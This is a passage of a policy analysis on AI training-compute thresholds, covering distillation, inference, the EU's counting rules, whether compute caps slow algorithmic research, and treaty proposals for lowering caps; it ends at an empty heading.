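For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the synthetic training data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, with OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o as the teacher. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Much less compute can improve a particular skill. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the study for the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC), cites a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training on synthetic data. The extra training took about 2%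 of the original compute. The gain was narrow, and small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones.

Developers also use models to rewrite and expand existing data. Kimi K2's Chinese developers used models to build whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

### Reward models and search

A reward model scores another model's answers so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones. Developers usually train reward models on their own chips, where an inspector can count the hours but can't easily tell which later model benefited. OpenAI researchers gave a "universal verifier" much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the company has not published how much compute it took.

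Epoch AI describes this work as computationally intensive because a laboratory might generate millions of answers. That alone is not very much. If a model with 400 billion parameters writes ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each, it performs

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 8 × 10^21 FLOP,

or about 0.02% of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. The cost rises steeply when a model searches for a good answer before learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only about 10^11 to train on it. A count limited to the training steps would have missed 99.8% of the work.

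### Further training of open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model's published parameters benefits from all the compute used to produce them, but an inspector who checks the downloader's chips sees only the additional training.

That training can be very cheap. The American research institute AllenAI built Tülu 405B on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One late stage, which taught the model to prefer better answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Meta's original run took about 76,000 times as much compute. (The figure for the late stage leaves out the models that wrote and graded the practice answers.)

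Training in step-by-step reasoning takes more compute and can improve a model more. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a hard American mathematics contest before reinforcement learning and 71% after it. The reinforcement learning used about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model, DeepSeek-V3. At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, 1,000 H100s would need 19 days for this, compared with about 100 days for the base model.

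These shares are probably out of date. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started at a 10% share would equal pre-training in about four to seven months. That pace can't have lasted long, but a regulator who counted only pre-training in late 2026 could be missing a large part of the total.

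### Extra computation when the model is used

A finished model can get better results by reasoning for longer about a question, or by answering it many times and selecting the best attempt. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while its reasoning model o1 scored 77% at a high setting. On difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI thinks o1 was GPT-4o with additional training that used less than 10% as much compute as the original pre-training, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the longer reasoning. Tools such as web search and a place to run code also improve results without more training.

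In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that none of the EU's threshold, the revoked American threshold and Britain's emerging code imposes duties on inference. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough compute at inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured.

Unlike training, this computation has to be repeated for every question. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters makes 100 attempts at a problem and writes 20,000 tokens each time. It performs

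2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^6) = 8 × 10^17 FLOP,

which takes one H100 about 34 minutes at 40% utilisation. A single answer of 1,000 tokens takes about a second. A million problems solved the slow way would occupy 64 H100s for a year. A cap on computing capacity therefore limits how widely anyone can use a model like this, but a cap on the training run doesn't. The chips belong to whoever runs the model, often a cloud company, and an inspector would correctly classify the work as inference.

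### What the EU counts

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to "cumulative" training compute. According to Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, this includes activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that President Biden's executive order, by contrast, did not specify how to treat fine-tuning.

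The JRC study proposes counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's practice games count under this test because each move came from the version of the program then in training. A synthetic dataset that could train any model does not count. The study compares such data with text written by people, and points out that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, or which model produced them. UltraFeedback, a public collection of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many with undisclosed training compute.

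These are good practical reasons, but the study acknowledges that the result conflicts with recital 111, which names synthetic data generation. As a compromise, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes compute spent on samples they discard. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The study came out three months after the guidelines, although the Joint Research Centre (2025) says its experts' work informed them.

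| Computation | JRC study | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Excluded if other models could reuse the data | Included unless the data are public |
| Running a teacher to produce scores for a student | Included | Not mentioned, but the general rule suggests including it |
| Training the teacher | Excluded | Excluded |
| Training a reward model | Excluded, unless the two models train each other | Excluded |
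| Merging trained models | Each model's own training included, with a shared base counted once | Training of the merged weights included |
| Building on existing weights | Only the largest original model's compute | Training of the existing weights included |
| Experiments that only teach researchers something | Excluded | Excluded |

Merging combines the parameters of several trained models into one. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, uses a further 10^25 FLOP to train each of three specialised versions, and merges them. Under the JRC proposal, the merged model has a cumulative compute of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding up the full history of each version would count the base model three times and give 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

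The study treats models assembled from existing parts more leniently. If a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture of experts, the study would count 10^25 FLOP, while the guidelines appear to require counting 10^26. The study acknowledges that its rule could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. It found no evidence that this was becoming common, but a binding cap would give developers a new reason to do it.

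Under the Commission's indicative test, someone who modifies another company's model takes on legal duties of their own if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24. The combined total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold, but the addition is 31% of the original. On the compute tests alone, neither company would have the duties that come with systemic risk, though the Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

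The permitted margins of error are also wide for a compute cap. The guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure. The JRC study would excuse developers from tracking operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for them. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, o1's reasoning training would have fallen within that exemption.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The July 2026 amendments to the Act left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). A few months earlier, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had found no independent technical check in any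 of the three jurisdictions it examined on whether developers had used distillation or fine-tuning to get round a threshold.

### A student under the cap and a teacher above it

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. A developer trains a student model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher is a model with 2 trillion active parameters, trained on 80 trillion tokens. It generates 15 trillion tokens, and the developer includes the best 5 trillion in the student's training data.

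| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) | 6 × 10^25 |
| Generating the data | 2 × (2 × 10^12) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (8 × 10^13) | 9.6 × 10^26 |
| Total | | 1.08 × 10^27 |

If the treaty counts only the final run, the student uses 6 × 10^25, or 60% of its allowance. Under the Commission's counting rules, the count is 1.2 × 10^26 and the run is illegal. If the developer published all 15 trillion tokens, the count would apparently fall back to 6 × 10^25, even though the computation would be the same. Neither the JRC proposal nor the guidelines would count the teacher's training. With that included, the total is 18 times the student's own run and 9 times the Commission's count.

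The student is not necessarily as capable as a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, because it sees only part of what the teacher can do and has a quarter as many active parameters. Adding the teacher's full compute to the student's would be unfair if the teacher served many other purposes. If the teacher had ten students, the same 9.6 × 10^26 operations would be added to each student's total. The JRC study treats the attribution problem as basically unsolved, because nobody can reliably convert an improvement in data quality into a number of operations.

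At 40% utilisation, generating the data would take about 42 million H100-hours, the same as training the student model. An inspector at the teacher model's data centre would almost certainly notice that much work, but might mistake it for ordinary use by customers.

### Would a universal cap cover the teacher?

Supporters of a cap can reply that training the teacher in this example would already break the treaty. If the limit applies to every large cluster, nobody may train a teacher with 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so it doesn't matter whether the student's count includes the teacher's compute. This is largely right for models trained in participating countries after the cap begins. The teacher and the student could each be trained with at most 10^26 FLOP.

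Developers could still build up compute over several generations of models. Each model would train within the cap and then generate training data for the next, so a fifth-generation model could have 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training behind it without any illegal run. Counting the compute used to train reused weights, as the Commission does, would not prevent this, because distillation passes on text or scores instead of weights. How much each generation would gain is uncertain. A student model that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to surpass it by much. AlphaGo Zero did surpass every earlier Go program by learning from its own searches, but it could use the rules of Go to determine who had won. The same approach should work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers.

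Models that already exist are a more immediate problem. If the rough public estimate of 10^27 FLOP for today's frontier models is right, they were trained with ten times the compute that a cap of 10^26 would allow. Their owners could use them as teachers to train better models under the cap than a newcomer could. A treaty might forbid this, but inspectors would have to distinguish answers written for customers from answers that later become training data. Inspectors could see the data in training transcripts, but not necessarily who or what had written it.

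A treaty can't recall a model's weights once a developer has released them. Sixteen H100s, the limit for unregistered clusters in MIRI's draft treaty, have enough memory to hold DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits per parameter. Even at 10% of their 16-bit peak speed, they could generate about 670 billion tokens a year. Ansari finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 mechanisms for governing inference, but rates none of them as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Checks by cloud companies also don't cover models that people run on their own machines.

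A country outside the agreement could train a teacher model above the cap and sell access to it. The treaty's inspectors would not see the teacher's training or its work for foreign customers. An order for 15 trillion tokens would probably leave traces in payment records, but developers can improve some skills with far less data. Tülu's preference training used about 150 million tokens, one hundred-thousandth of that order. If the outside country published the teacher's weights instead, developers everywhere could generate their own data, leaving no purchase to trace.

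## Whether a hardware cap also slows software progress

A cap on hardware would be easier to maintain if it also slowed the search for better algorithms. Researchers test ideas by training models, so with fewer chips they can run fewer tests. If algorithmic efficiency then rises more slowly, regulators don't have to lower the cap as fast. But if research needs little compute, efficiency will keep tripling each year or faster under the cap. *The Closing Window* warns that controls on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

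### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tries to measure how much compute algorithmic research has taken. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. They include architectures, optimisers, data filtering and ways of dividing a model among many chips. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model for the original paper, including comparison runs, and recorded the combined peak speed of the chips used.

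Some of the most important work needed very little compute. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat them all in 28 hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these are faster ways to calculate exactly the same result, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Developing them may still require many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory needs among chips, was developed on hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

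For the other innovations, the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware capacity rose about 2.1-fold. The amount of computing a dollar buys rose about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then tested how many of the innovations would have fit under various compute caps. Capping each project at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of them. The table applies the same test to round-number caps, using the figures in Barnett's list.

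| Maximum FLOP for one project | Innovations that fit, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 18 |
| 10^22 | 24 |
| 10^23 | 29 |
| 10^24 | 36 |

The most compute-intensive of the 36 innovations took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, so even the strictest training cap under discussion, 10^24 FLOP, would have allowed every project. Together they took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

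That may change as research uses more compute. Barnett expects that if the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s and about 10^24 FLOP. The FLOP figure leaves out innovations with negligible operations. Caps at those levels might slow software progress.

### What the count leaves out

Barnett could only count what researchers published, which leaves out failed experiments, early trials and much of the later work to confirm that an idea holds up in larger models. The missing part is probably large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to final training runs and the other 90% went to experiments, meaning any training that did not directly shape a released model.

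The hardware result is less well supported than the result for operations, because Barnett found no hardware figure for 13 of the innovations, including ten of the twelve that took more than 10^22 FLOP. The finding that eight H100s would have been enough for about half therefore depends mostly on the smaller projects.

Barnett's list also excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It gives every innovation equal weight, so losing half of them could mean losing much more or much less than half the progress.

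Other limitations make caps look more effective than they would be. The researchers behind the innovations on Barnett's list had no cap to work around. Under a cap, they could have run smaller tests, abandoned poor ideas sooner and used their chips for longer. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year. That is at least as many operations as were needed for any one of 29 of the 36 innovations, although some of those also required more chips at once.

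### Innovations that need scale

The main evidence against Barnett's conclusion is that the most valuable innovations may work best in large models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance of data and model size. They warn that such an innovation may look modest in a small test, so a limit on compute could keep researchers from discovering it as well as using it. They expect that limits on compute growth, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports similar research from the University of Chicago, in which the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

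DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, corrected OpenAI's earlier advice to put most extra compute into larger models. Later researchers traced OpenAI's error partly to the small size of the models in its experiments. Chinchilla took about 10^23 FLOP, which makes it one of the seven most compute-intensive innovations on Barnett's list.

The transformer is a counterexample, because a low cap would have reduced its benefit without preventing its discovery. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was already about 77 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 2017 compute levels. Its advantage grew later, but researchers didn't need a huge experiment to notice it.

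Past innovations may also favour large models because companies planned to build them. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility, and Barnett expects that strong caps could shift research towards methods that suit small budgets. If so, estimates based on past innovations understate how much progress researchers could make under a cap.

### Can researchers replace compute?

Economists ask how easily one input to research can replace another. With fewer chips, a laboratory could hire more people to choose its experiments carefully. A standard formula for this is

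R = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × W^ρ)^(1/ρ).

R is research effort, K is the compute for experiments and W is the work of researchers, each set to 1 at today's level. The halves give compute and work equal weight, which is a simplification. The number ρ describes how well compute and work can replace each other. Plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other when ρ is positive, but the scarcer input holds back the whole effort when ρ is negative.

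Suppose a treaty cuts experiment compute to a tenth and ρ is −0.2. Then K^ρ is about 1.58, and

R = (½ × 1.58 + ½)^(−5) ≈ 0.28.

Research effort (R) falls by 72%, even though the laboratory keeps all its researchers. To restore it, the laboratory would need about 81 times as much work from them. With today's compute, even unlimited work would raise R only to (½)^(−5) = 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts this limit at about 30. So if a treaty cut compute more than 32-fold, no amount of extra work could restore the old pace.

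Nobody knows ρ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate it from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, by examining whether the companies used more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Economists express this response as an elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 / (1 − ρ). Compute and labour are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

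Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured compute in plain operations, which means that researchers could replace compute fairly easily. The elasticity was about zero when they measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, which means that researchers could not replace those experiments at all.

The table shows what a tenfold cut in experiment compute would do in each case. The last column assumes that efficiency was tripling every year before the cut and that progress is proportional to research effort.

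| Elasticity | Research effort after the cut | Work needed to restore it | New yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | No amount is enough | 1.1-fold |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 28% | 81 times as much | 1.4-fold |
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as much | 1.7-fold |

The data can't show which row is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. In one check, calculating compute prices differently reduced the higher elasticity to 0.89, just below the dividing line. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the whole debate rests on weak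 data. A company could improve the data by giving its research teams random amounts of compute and staff, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive.

### A cap on runs may not restrict experiments

The tenfold cut in these examples applies to all the compute a laboratory uses for experiments. A cap on the size of a training run might not reduce that compute at all, because most experiments are much smaller than the final run and, under the European Commission's guidelines, would not count towards its total.

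A cap on the size of training runs could even free up compute for research. Suppose a company uses 90% of its compute for experiments and 10% for one final run, and a cap makes that run ten times smaller. The company can move 9% of its total compute from the run to experiments, which then have 10% more than before.

The effect is larger if progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest model. Whitfill and Wu calculate their number as

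experiments = x × research compute / training compute,

where x is how much researchers gain by extrapolating from smaller tests. If a run at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. With x = 1, a company that has 9 × 10^27 FLOP for research and trains models with 10^27 can afford nine full-size experiments. If a cap limits its models to 10^26 FLOP, it can afford 90. The assumption that usually supports a compute bottleneck therefore implies that a run cap makes research at the permitted size easier. The methods it finds might still be worth less than those that larger models would have made possible.

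A cap on capacity works differently, because it limits the chips available for experiments as well as for final runs. A treaty meant to slow algorithmic research could therefore use this kind of cap.

### AI systems as researchers

AI systems can now do part of the researchers' work, so W could grow very quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that AI companies have published about themselves. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of its research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so the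 share must have started at 1% or less.

These self-reported figures probably overstate the effect on research, since more code doesn't mean proportionally more discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how productive AI would have to make researchers for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That works out to

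4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each point is growing. Below the threshold, efficiency gains would gradually slow if the number of people and the amount of compute stayed fixed.

AI can also get more out of the same compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight research tasks with a limit of 40 H100-hours each. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

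If the result carried over to frontier research, it would make up for losing about half of the compute used for experiments. That is a big assumption, because the tasks were small and easy to score, and the multiplier measures time saved on one chip, which isn't the same as needing fewer chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a truly new component. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found no consistent improvement when research agents got faster chips, and concluded that poor experiment design was holding them back.

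### Research paid for with inference

A training cap leaves developers free to use finished models for research. To an inspector, this work would look like ordinary inference, even if the model was designing its successor. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

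Careful thought takes little compute compared with a large experiment. A model with 200 billion active parameters performs about 8 × 10^16 FLOP to write 200,000 tokens, which takes one H100 about 13 minutes at 10% of its 16-bit peak. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. The model became 1.38 times as efficient with its experiment compute, while the total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement.

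When ρ is −0.2, offsetting a tenfold compute cut takes an 81-fold increase in research work, so a thousandfold increase would be far more than enough. But if nothing can replace experiments, progress would be limited by the few chips available to run them, even with millions of AI researchers.

### How much slowing to expect

Barnett's figures suggest that capping individual runs would barely slow the discovery of software improvements, even if the cap were 10^24 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a cap would slow software progress somewhat in practice, because developers who couldn't increase the size of their runs would miss the gains that grow with scale. Neither study tested a cap directly.

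Deep cuts in total capacity would probably slow software progress noticeably. After a tenfold cut, the substitution estimates imply that efficiency would at first rise at 10% to 46% of its former rate. If efficiency had been tripling every year, the time needed to cut a capability's compute requirement tenfold would lengthen from about 2 years to between 4.5 and 21 years. Automated research could remove most of that delay unless experiments are close to irreplaceable, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on whether they are as mixed. If regulators count on the delay when they set a cap, the cap could therefore become too loose within a few years.

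## Ways to keep a cap meaningful as efficiency rises

A fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models every year as methods improve. How a government should adjust the limit depends on what the limit is for. To stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous capability, it has to lower the limit as less compute is needed to reach that capability. To supervise the most advanced models, it has to raise the limit, because developers keep making their largest training runs larger.

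The two limits diverge quickly. Suppose 10^25 FLOP suited both purposes in 2023. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the limit that holds back the same capability in 2026 is

10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the limit that captures the same group of leading models is

10^25 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is about 1,700 times higher.

### The proposed limits

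Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals and found that they generally start oversight at less compute than existing laws do. Several have more than one threshold. *Taking control* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would require a regulator's review above a "danger threshold" and allow only one secure international laboratory to continue above a higher "moratorium threshold". Tolga Bilge's draft treaty adds a threshold at which even a joint laboratory would have to stop.

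The strictest outright ban in the table is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft treaty with the 16-H100 limit on unregistered clusters. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) would allow licensed runs up to 10^27 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites 10^25 FLOP as a common choice for an initial ceiling.

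| Proposal | Oversight starts at | Ban starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24, except in one international laboratory |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22, or any cluster above 16 H100s | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of existing models |
| Bilge | 10^23, in a joint laboratory only | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | No separate figure |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10^25 | No separate figure |
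| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, cited as a common figure | No separate figure |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^25, by licence | 10^27 |

The compute thresholds for the outright bans differ by a factor of up to 1,000. If efficiency triples each year, developers held to 10^24 FLOP would need a little over six years to reach the effective compute that a 10^27 cap allows today. If it rises sixfold each year, they would need just under four. A cap of 10^27 would also require little or no change in the size of today's largest runs, if the rough public estimate of their size is right.

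### Lowering the cap over time

The most direct way to hold a capability back is to lower the cap as efficiency rises. Proposals differ on how often to revisit it. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties review the figure at least once a year. According to Scholefield and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, suggests that regulators may need to revise thresholds every couple of months.

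The interval matters because the cap becomes looser between reviews. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can reach three times the intended effective compute just before an annual review. With a review every two months, the excess never goes above

3^(1/6) ≈ 1.2,

or 20%. At a sixfold yearly gain it stays below 35%.

Reviewers also need a way to choose the new figure. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model, the regulator would lower the cap. For example, if the best earlier model took 10^25 FLOP to reach the score and a new one takes 4 × 10^24, the cap would fall to 40% of its previous level. Their proposal includes a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

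This method depends on developers revealing their best results. A company that reports a more efficient way to train lowers its own cap, so it has a reason to keep quiet or to let its model do badly on the tests. A single result can also mislead. If a regulator attributed the whole gap in compute between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 to progress, and none of it to Meta's inefficiency, it would lower the cap too far.

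Politics may be a bigger obstacle than measurement. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without the full approval of the European Parliament. Yet Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. They presumably want a higher threshold, since Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the current one within months. Lowering a binding cap would be harder, because it would take away compute that companies are already allowed to use.

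The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto, so either could stop the cap from falling.

A treaty could reverse that default by lowering the cap automatically every year unless both countries agreed to hold it. Neither country could then block a reduction alone. But negotiators would have to choose the rate of reduction in advance, and an error in that rate would compound every year.

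Regulators also need a way to apply a lower cap to chips that companies already own. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which each chip is licensed for a set number of operations and stops or slows down after completing them. The owner then needs a new licence, which the authority can issue for fewer operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that firmware updates could add this to existing chips within about a year, but a well-resourced owner might tamper with the firmware or forge a licence. A developer could also split a training run into pieces that each stay within budget.

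### Starting with a low cap

A cap set well below the dangerous level can stay unchanged for longer as efficiency improves. Each tenfold reduction in the initial cap adds about two years if efficiency triples annually, or a little over a year if it grows sixfold annually.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP partly for this reason. They argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low. When they wrote, their limit was slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. Efficiency gains have already used up some of that margin. After one more year of threefold progress, a run of 10^24 FLOP should produce a model about as capable as one that previously took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the compute used for DeepSeek-V3.

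The cap has serious drawbacks. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the cap would forbid anyone to train another. It would also stop useful systems along with dangerous ones. To limit these effects, the draft would let people keep using existing models and allow exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. It also cites older treaties that set limits below what states already had, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

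A low cap is also harder to police, because a cluster just large enough to break it is far too small for a satellite to detect. This is why the draft combines the cap with the limit of 16 H100s. Under Scher and colleagues' fairly optimistic assumptions, a cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only a week to reach 10^22.

### How the MIRI agreement handles software

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. That could take decades, and a cap on operations alone would not last that long. Their proposed agreement therefore covers algorithmic efficiency as well as physical compute, and it is the most complete attempt so far to control both.

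Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the banned level but enough to be monitored. Before training, it gives the treaty's technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the number of operations. Inspectors from the United States and China come to the data centre, and both must approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

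The whitelist addresses gains in algorithmic efficiency, which hardware checks cannot detect. If monitored developers can use only approved methods, their algorithmic efficiency should stay close to the level those methods allow. A new method in the code would also be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

The draft closes several other gaps. It counts operations as their 16-bit equivalent or in the format the chips actually used, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer can't reduce the count by switching to shorter number formats. It treats any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, which has a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero used more than six times that amount, so it would be illegal. The preference training that improved Tülu 405B would not even need to be reported.

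Companies would have to show their most valuable secrets to inspectors from a rival state. The draft would require access to be logged and forbid inspectors to take data away, but an experienced engineer could still remember a good idea. The technical body would also have to pass everything it learned to both governments. For a company that expects to compete again after the agreement ends, these disclosures may do more harm than the cap.

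The whitelist also doesn't cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval. Two thirds of the innovations on Barnett's list took no more compute than that to develop, so a researcher could find a better method on a small cluster without showing an inspector any code. To prevent that, the treaty would have to restrict the research itself.

### Restricting research

The agreement would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover work on better AI chips, better ways to make them, and training methods designed for scattered clusters. The technical body would classify each activity as "controlled" or "prohibited". States would have to monitor controlled research and ban prohibited research, including teaching, funding or publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted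 as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for them. First, ordinary progress would keep shrinking the clusters that inspectors have to find, until they had to monitor home computers. Second, a sudden discovery could do the same without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Third, a completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that a cap would have no effect on it.

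*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) similarly concludes that governments will probably need some restrictions on research if they want to restrain AI for more than a few months. A few months is about right for the fastest estimate of progress, 60-fold a year. At threefold a year, a cap that started low enough could last considerably longer without any restrictions on research.

Barnett's stronger point is that algorithmic progress is hard for governments to undo. *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways in which they could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is, with continued algorithmic progress rated almost impossible to reverse. Governments can't take back the knowledge of a method once it is published, whereas they can raise a cap that turns out to be too strict.

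Governments and scientists have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private person discovered it. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. These cases show that such controls are possible, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they may not work for AI. Much AI research can be done with a few chips and a good idea, whereas nuclear research also needed rare materials.

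### Checking what researchers do

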